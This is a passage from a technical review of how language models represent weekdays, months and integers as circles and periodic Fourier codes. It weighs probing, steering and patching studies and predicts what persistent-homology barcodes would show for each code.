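Circular probes found the starting day or month at its own token throughout the layers. At the final token, they found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model does the addition. This search covered only the first five principal components, so it could have missed a weaker circle at layer 18. The researchers had to enlarge the Fourier features tenfold to steer the answers, which suggests that other parts of the activation contribute. They caution that the mechanism may be specific to this model.

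These findings only partly conflict with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the starting day at its own token, before the model had copied it to the final token. Both studies find a circle at the starting day's token. The circle that Engels and colleagues found for the answer, at layer 25 of Mistral, may likewise come after the calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* is mainly evidence against their suggestion that the model adds angles, as in the Clock or Pizza algorithms, although that suggestion could still be right for Mistral.

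An H1 bar at layer 18 would not show whether the period is 10 or 12, since either could produce it. A missing bar would not be evidence against base-10 addition, because equally strong periods of 10, 5 and 2 give no loop. The angle around a detected loop would be more useful, because a sum of 14 would have the same angle as a sum of 2 if the period is 12, and as a sum of 4 if it is 10.

### Moving along the curve

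Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that the shape of the activations affects what a model outputs. They also used Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer, mostly at layer 28 of 32, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the square roots of the model's output probabilities, which make ordinary distances between distributions meaningful.

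Distances along the two curves matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations matched distances along the output curve less closely, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.53. On a perfect flat circle, straight-line distances and distances along the circle have a correlation of at least 0.97. The correlation of 0.53 for months therefore suggests uneven spacing or substantial differences between months that the circle does not capture, either of which could shorten an H1 bar.

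Wurgaft and colleagues then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed in calendar order, for instance from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. They measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs:

| Task | Along the curve | Along a straight line |
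|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |

They also searched for activations that would produce a chosen path of outputs. The paths they found followed the activation curve better than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 versus 0.42 for weekdays and 0.75 versus 0.32 for months.

These results support the order of the days and the usefulness of following the curve, but they don't test whether the activations form a loop. A closed curve through seven averages is a loop wherever the averages lie. The method also works without a loop. For letters and ages, which lie on open curves, the two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.999. Layer 28 is also close to the output, so the curve may mostly reflect the answer the model is about to give.

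### A ring or seven clusters

If the weekday circle is a continuous ring, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should represent a time between the two days. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in layer 30 of Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that the days are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They drew the same kind of closed curve as Wurgaft and colleagues, but at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." As they moved the activation around the curve at constant speed, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. When they did this at layer 28 instead, the output changed more smoothly. They conclude that the smooth steering reported by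 Wurgaft and colleagues depends on intervening in a late layer.

They also measured how strongly a tiny change at the weekday's token affects a late layer. The table gives this sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days:

| Model | All directions combined | Along the ring | Towards or away from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12 | 3.71 | 1.14 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.30 | 6.68 | 1.39 |
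| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 | 0.98 |

Gupta and colleagues interpret low sensitivity in a region as a sign that a model normally produces activations there, but they acknowledge that it isn't clear how reliable this sign is. The contrast in sensitivity is large only along the ring, and in GPT-2 XL it is modest even there. Part of the effect comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, but the seven peaks remained after the researchers removed these names from the output.

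#### Looking for something between the days

Their other experiments test what might lie between the days, starting with time of day. Adding clock times to a sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Moving the activation up to halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction away from the circle, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents time of day, but mostly outside the weekday circle.

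Uncertainty is the second candidate. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured one day. When the wording favoured neither day, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle, and their mean radius was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than for prompts that expressed certainty. They stayed close to the direction of one of the two days and did not spread along the arc between them. For neighbouring days, the two directions were too close to separate the groups cleanly.

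Finally, they took 49,678 short excerpts of web text ending in a weekday and analysed 32,799 of them. The activations for each day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. To find the cause, they replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together without rotating them around the circle. After they subtracted the average of the seven versions, the spread fell to 0.23 times the radius and seven clusters remained.

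The best reply is that these tests cover only a few possible meanings. In the Mistral circles of Engels and colleagues, "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. Gupta and colleagues' web excerpts all end in one of the seven weekdays, so they don't test words like these. Weekdays are also unusually discrete, as Gupta and colleagues point out, so a circle of colours might behave differently. For the weekdays themselves, the evidence favours clusters over a ring that encodes time continuously.

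#### What the barcode can distinguish

With one average activation per weekday, a barcode can't help at all. Seven clusters and seven samples from a continuous ring give the same seven points and the same bar. Many activations per day can make a difference, mainly to where the bar begins:

| Points around a circle of radius 1 | Birth | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Seven averages | 0.87 | 1.95 |
| Seven dense clusters of radius 0.1 | 0.67 | 1.75 |
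| A dense, thin ring | close to 0 | 1.73 |

All three have a long H1 bar, so the bar gives no information about the arcs. The number of connected pieces, β0, distinguishes the cases more clearly. The clusters remain seven pieces until scale 0.67, while the ring is a single piece even at a very small scale.

Using this difference requires prompts that could fill the arcs between days, such as those with times of day or words like "weekend". A point cloud from plain weekday sentences may have gaps only because the sentences don't mention anything between the days. High-dimensional noise also raises the loop's birth value, which makes a ring look more like clusters. Averaging all prompts for each day would reduce the noise but also remove any points between the days. Averaging separately for phrases such as "early Monday" and "late Monday" would keep those points.

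How natural text is prepared matters too. Gupta and colleagues' raw activations were scattered so widely that points from different days overlapped, and their barcode might miss the circle. They subtracted the average of each excerpt's seven matched versions, which would make the loop much easier to detect.

The barcode depends only on where the activations lie, so even a ring with no gaps would not show that the model responds smoothly along it. The steps that Gupta and colleagues describe and the smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues describe concern how later layers use the activations, so only interventions can settle that part of the dispute.

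## Periodic codes for integers in language models

Researchers have used Fourier analysis, probes and interventions to find periodic codes for integers in many pretrained language models. It is less obvious why a model would place integers on a circle than weekdays or months, because ordinary integers don't wrap around. We searched in October 2026 and found no published significance test for an H1 bar in a pretrained language model's representations of integers. The bars described below are therefore predictions, and uncited figures are again our own calculations for idealised codes.

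### Several periods in one model

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add two numbers, each up to 260. The model correctly answered 99.74 per cent of new questions such as "Put together 15 and 93." Its embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520 had Fourier peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

To see how a language model adds two numbers, researchers converted the output of each attention module and MLP into scores for the possible answers. Some outputs raised the scores of all numbers close to the correct sum, while others raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the sum when divided by a small number such as 2. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. The scores can be described as a sum of waves over the possible answers. Waves with long periods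 thus narrow the answer to numbers near 108, and waves with short periods pick out the exact number among them.

They tested this by filtering. They changed each output as little as possible, so that its contribution to the scores no longer contained either the periods above about 10 or the shorter ones, which include 10 itself. The table shows the accuracy that remained:

| Filtered outputs | Long periods removed | Short periods removed |
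|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing the long periods from the MLPs led to errors of 10, 50 or 100, usually with the correct last digit. Removing the short periods from attention led to errors smaller than 6.

The short periods come from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on addition from scratch, it reached 94.4 per cent accuracy but had no peaks at those periods. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54 per cent from scratch, but 100 per cent in all five runs that started with frozen pretrained embeddings. Those embeddings may help for other reasons too, since they contain more than Fourier features.

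The filters show that periodic patterns in the scores matter, but they don't show that the activations form a circle. The periods they found would also make a loop hard to detect. A period of 2.5 repeats four times in every ten numbers, so all four periods depend only on the last digit. If the four are equally strong, the closest digits differ by 2, so the even digits form one ring and the odd digits another, each with a bar from 2.53 to 2.94. Their persistence ratio is only 1.16, the highest of any loop in the code.

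### A circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the errors affected a single digit. This suggested that the model represents each digit separately.

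A separate circular probe for each digit position and layer places the digit t in base b at the angle 2πt/b. The probes were trained on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. In base 10, they recovered every digit of 91 per cent of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from the third onwards. Most other bases stayed below 20 per cent, although base 5 did better. Placing the whole number on a single circle worked less than 1 per cent of the time.

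The failures in other bases show that such probes can't fit just any labelling. However, the probes could also succeed on a model with ten unrelated vectors for each digit position, because the test numbers, though new, contained only digits the probes had been trained on.

Intervening on the activations gives better evidence of a circle. In prompts such as "375 + 0 =", Levy and Geva flipped the activation within the plane of one digit's probe. This moves the digit to the opposite side of its circle, so flipping the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A random replacement would succeed in 0.1 per cent of cases.

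If the ten digits had perpendicular vectors of equal length, the flipped activation would still be more similar to the old digit than to the intended one (0.6 compared with 0.4). The successful interventions are therefore evidence for a circle. Their success rate was low, so other codes remain possible, and Levy and Geva note that some information may have moved to later tokens before they intervened at layer 3.

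*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in deeper layers, where digits form clear clusters in a circular layout.

Separate digit circles should give the clearest barcode of the codes in this section. If the three circles are equally large and perpendicular, the numbers 0 to 999 lie on a three-dimensional torus. Their barcode has three long H1 bars, one per digit, from 0.62 to 1.90, and 1,998 short ones from 0.62 to 0.87. The bars alone wouldn't establish a digit code, because smooth circles of periods 10 and 100 also give two long bars for the numbers 0 to 99. To tell the codes apart, we would have to check whether the second angle advances with every number or only when the tens digit changes.

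### The helix and the clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined several periods and a straight line in one formula. They studied a + b, with both numbers between 0 and 99, in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of the problems correctly. They modelled the activation at the token for a as

h(a) = C · B(a), with B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)).

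Linear regression finds the matrix C, which assigns a direction to each of these functions. The full version uses periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which gives nine functions, although the sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number.

The first three periods came from Fourier peaks in GPT-J. The peak at period 2 appeared with 360 numbers but not with 361, because a Fourier transform of an odd number of points has no component of period exactly 2. Period 100 was included because it was strong and because we write numbers in base 10.

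#### Replacing an activation with its fit

To find out whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a problem a′ + b and replaced the activation at a′ with the fitted one for a. They measured how much the model's score for a + b rose, and did the same for five other tasks. The table gives the largest average rise in any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the largest rise with the actual activation for a:

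| Task | Helix | Circles without the line | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

Even the actual activation had little effect on *a* mod 2, so small differences look large in that row. For addition, the circles alone did almost as well as the helix, and much better than a polynomial with the same number of terms. The helix did worse than principal components on division, multiplication and the equation, so it doesn't capture all the information the model has about a number.

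Two controls strengthen the result for addition. The helix still worked for numbers left out of the fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the effect depends on the order of the numbers and not just on having enough dimensions to tell them apart.

#### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the Clock algorithm known from modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. In some layers, the nine functions of a + b reproduced the last token's effect better than 27 principal components.

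This is good evidence for the Clock's inputs and result, but not for the rotation, because Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines to get the sine and cosine of the sum. The helix for a + b was also less influential in Llama-3.1-8B, which they think uses modified algorithms.

#### The bars of the fitted helix

If the four Fourier features are equally strong and the code has no straight part, numbers with the same last digit are closest together, so each last digit forms its own ring, such as 0, 10, 20, ..., 90. The barcode then has ten long bars from 0.62 to 1.90, but these loops come from the period-100 feature and follow the tens digit. All ten disappear if the straight part rises by more than about 2.4 radii over 100 numbers.

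The rings probably don't close in GPT-J. After its first layer, the distance between two numbers keeps growing with their difference up to 99, though more and more slowly. At equal strength, the periods 10, 5 and 2 don't form a loop of their own, as shown earlier. GPT-J may therefore have no long H1 bar for the numbers 0 to 99, even though replacing its activations with the helix preserves most of their effect on addition.

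GPT-J's first principal component for numbers jumps at 100, which suggests that the model stores three-digit numbers in a different region. A point cloud of the numbers 0 to 360 could then have gaps or loops caused by this jump rather than by a periodic code.

### When a Fourier peak gives a usable remainder

The comparison of an LSTM and a transformer described earlier showed that a Fourier peak doesn't guarantee a readable last digit. Fu and colleagues also investigated what makes the difference. They trained transformers with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text, altered in various ways, and tested linear probes on the embeddings. On their scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

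| Training text | Probe score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| No two numbers visible to each other | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by sequences from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random according to its overall frequency | about 0 |

All five models had almost the same Fourier peaks. The frequency of each number in text is therefore enough to produce the peaks, but a model learns usable remainders only when it is trained on numbers in context.

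Architecture also matters. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward to its output, raised the LSTM's score from chance to 39. Without them, the positions of numbers with the same last digit varied far more in some directions than in others, and this variation hid the periodic part.

Large pretrained models encode remainders in a form that linear probes can read. In eight models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 all scored above 98. Probes for remainders modulo 7 stayed near chance in seven of the models but scored 84 in the largest, DeepSeek-V3. A search restricted to periods that divide 10 could therefore miss part of a large model's code.

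#### Nine digits and three digits

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits and the tokenizer split them into groups of three, so each token of the answer was a sum modulo 1000, sometimes with a carried 1. In the other version, every number and sum was below 1000 and had a single token, so no sum had to be reduced modulo 1000.

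A circular probe correctly identified the last digit of 84 per cent of test numbers in a model trained on nine-digit addition, but only 11 per cent in one trained on three-digit addition. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The number base also affected which remainders the model learned. A model trained on six-digit addition in base 15 learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, while one trained in base 16 learned no usable remainders. The periods therefore depend on how the task presents the numbers.

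A barcode computed in the probe's plane would be misleading, because a model without a usable code could get a longer bar than a model with one. The probe scales every projected embedding to length 1, so all 1,000 points lie on a circle whatever the embeddings contain. If an unsuccessful probe scatters them at random around the circle, the largest gap averages 0.75 per cent of the circumference, and the persistence ratio is about 37. Ideally, a successful probe produces ten tight, evenly spaced clusters, which have a ratio of only about 3.

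The original embeddings are a better choice for the barcode. We expect no loop that follows the last digit in the three-digit model. The nine-digit model could have one, but only if period 10 is clearly stronger than the other periods it has learned.

### Visible circles with little control

Even a clear circle may have only a small effect on the answer. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied addition and subtraction in Gemma4-12B, which can read problems as text or as images. They searched layer 43 for a 22-dimensional subspace that controls the answer. Copying an activation's coordinates in this subspace from one problem to a second made the model give the first problem's complete answer in 69 to 86 per cent of cases.

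A circle ordered by the last digit of the answer appears in Gemma around layer 35. To measure the circle's importance, the directions of the subspace were sorted by how closely they align with Fourier features. The 11 best-aligned directions recovered 23 per cent of the full effect and the other 11 recovered about 7 per cent, so most of the effect depended on changing both sets together. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 11 best-aligned directions recovered 84 per cent.

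The comparison isn't quite fair, because Llama's subspace apparently had only 16 directions, so 11 of them are a larger share. A second experiment supports the same conclusion. When Juan and colleagues steered the activations directly along Fourier features, the intended number became Llama's top prediction 52 per cent of the time, but Gemma's only about 5 per cent of the time, which is near chance.

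Both models could have a clear H1 bar in a plane fitted to period 10, because the barcode doesn't measure how much the plane affects the answer. In the full 22-dimensional subspace, Gemma's circle might not produce a noticeable bar.

#### The same shape in different directions

Juan and colleagues also compared Gemma's subspaces for text and images. Using the subspace from one format in the other recovered 53 per cent of the effect for the same operation. Fitting a rotation and a single change of scale raised this to 91 per cent. The model thus arranges the numbers in nearly the same shape for both formats, but in different directions.

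Persistent homology can't detect a rotation between the text and image representations, because rotation leaves all distances unchanged. The fitted scale factor from text to images was about 0.65, which would make the bars about 35 per cent shorter but leave the persistence ratios the same. Matching barcodes therefore wouldn't show that the model uses the same directions for text and images.

Gemma writes its answer one digit at a time. Just before it starts, nine of the 22 directions mainly control the next digit, while the other 13 still identify the whole number. When Juan and colleagues swapped the coordinates along those 13 directions between answers such as 52 and 57, the first digit stayed the same, but the second changed to that of the other answer in 78 per cent of cases. A loop at this position could follow either the next digit or the whole answer, so its angles need to be compared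 with both.

### Counting and comparing

Some tasks depend only on the size of a number. For example, a model that breaks text into lines of a fixed width has to track how many characters it has written. Gurnee and colleagues found curved representations of this count, which the model manipulates to place line breaks (cited in Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*).

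A character count does not wrap around within a line, so we expect an open curve. It would have no H1 bar unless its ends, or two distant stretches of it, came close together, as in the 300° arc discussed earlier.

Hindupur and colleagues themselves studied comparison in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using prompts that end "The maximum of 60 and 10 is", with different pairs of two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers lie on a curve, but a single direction in layer 13 was enough to influence the model's choice. An attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. There the two numbers have nearly perpendicular directions, v₁ and v₂, and the activation contains

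v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers and the functions f₁ and f₂ convert each number into a position along its direction. The pairs therefore spread over a plane, with those where the first number is larger on one side of a line.

Neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these local results. Freezing 12 of these neurons greatly weakened the effect of interventions in the plane. The model then stores the position of the larger number, not its value. When the researchers copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, a successful intervention made the model answer 3, the number in the first position.

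These results support comparison by size, but Levy and Geva found a different pattern in Llama 3 8B. When two numbers differed in only one digit, the model chose wrongly in 6 per cent of cases for the units, 3 per cent for the tens and 8 per cent for the hundreds. If it relied on a noisy, evenly spaced number line, it should have made by far the most errors when the units differed. The findings may differ because the studies used different models. Hindupur and colleagues also chose pairs with different first digits, so they didn't test whether Qwen can separate numbers such as 52 and 53 in the same way.

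Points along the single direction lie on a line, so they can't produce an H1 bar. All pairs of evenly spaced numbers in the plane would form a grid, whose only loops are small squares with a persistence ratio of 1.41. The full activations might still produce a longer bar if the curve bends far enough. That bar would describe a real feature of the activations, but not the part that Hindupur and colleagues found to control the comparison.

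### Controls for a first significance test

The retrained models of Fu and colleagues would make good controls for a test of H1 bars. Training on text with randomly redrawn numbers preserves the architecture, the surrounding words, the frequency of every number and the Fourier peaks, but removes the usable remainders. If the loop in an ordinary model has a higher persistence ratio than the longest-lived loop in every retrained model, number frequencies alone are unlikely to explain it. As with networks trained on shuffled answers, the test would need at least 19 retrained models with different random seeds.

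The addition models could help check whether the test works. A loop that follows the last digit should be easier to find in the nine-digit addition model than in the three-digit one. In the base-15 model, any loop should follow remainders modulo 15 or 5. If the test also found a last-digit loop in the three-digit model, the loop would probably come from how the activations were prepared.
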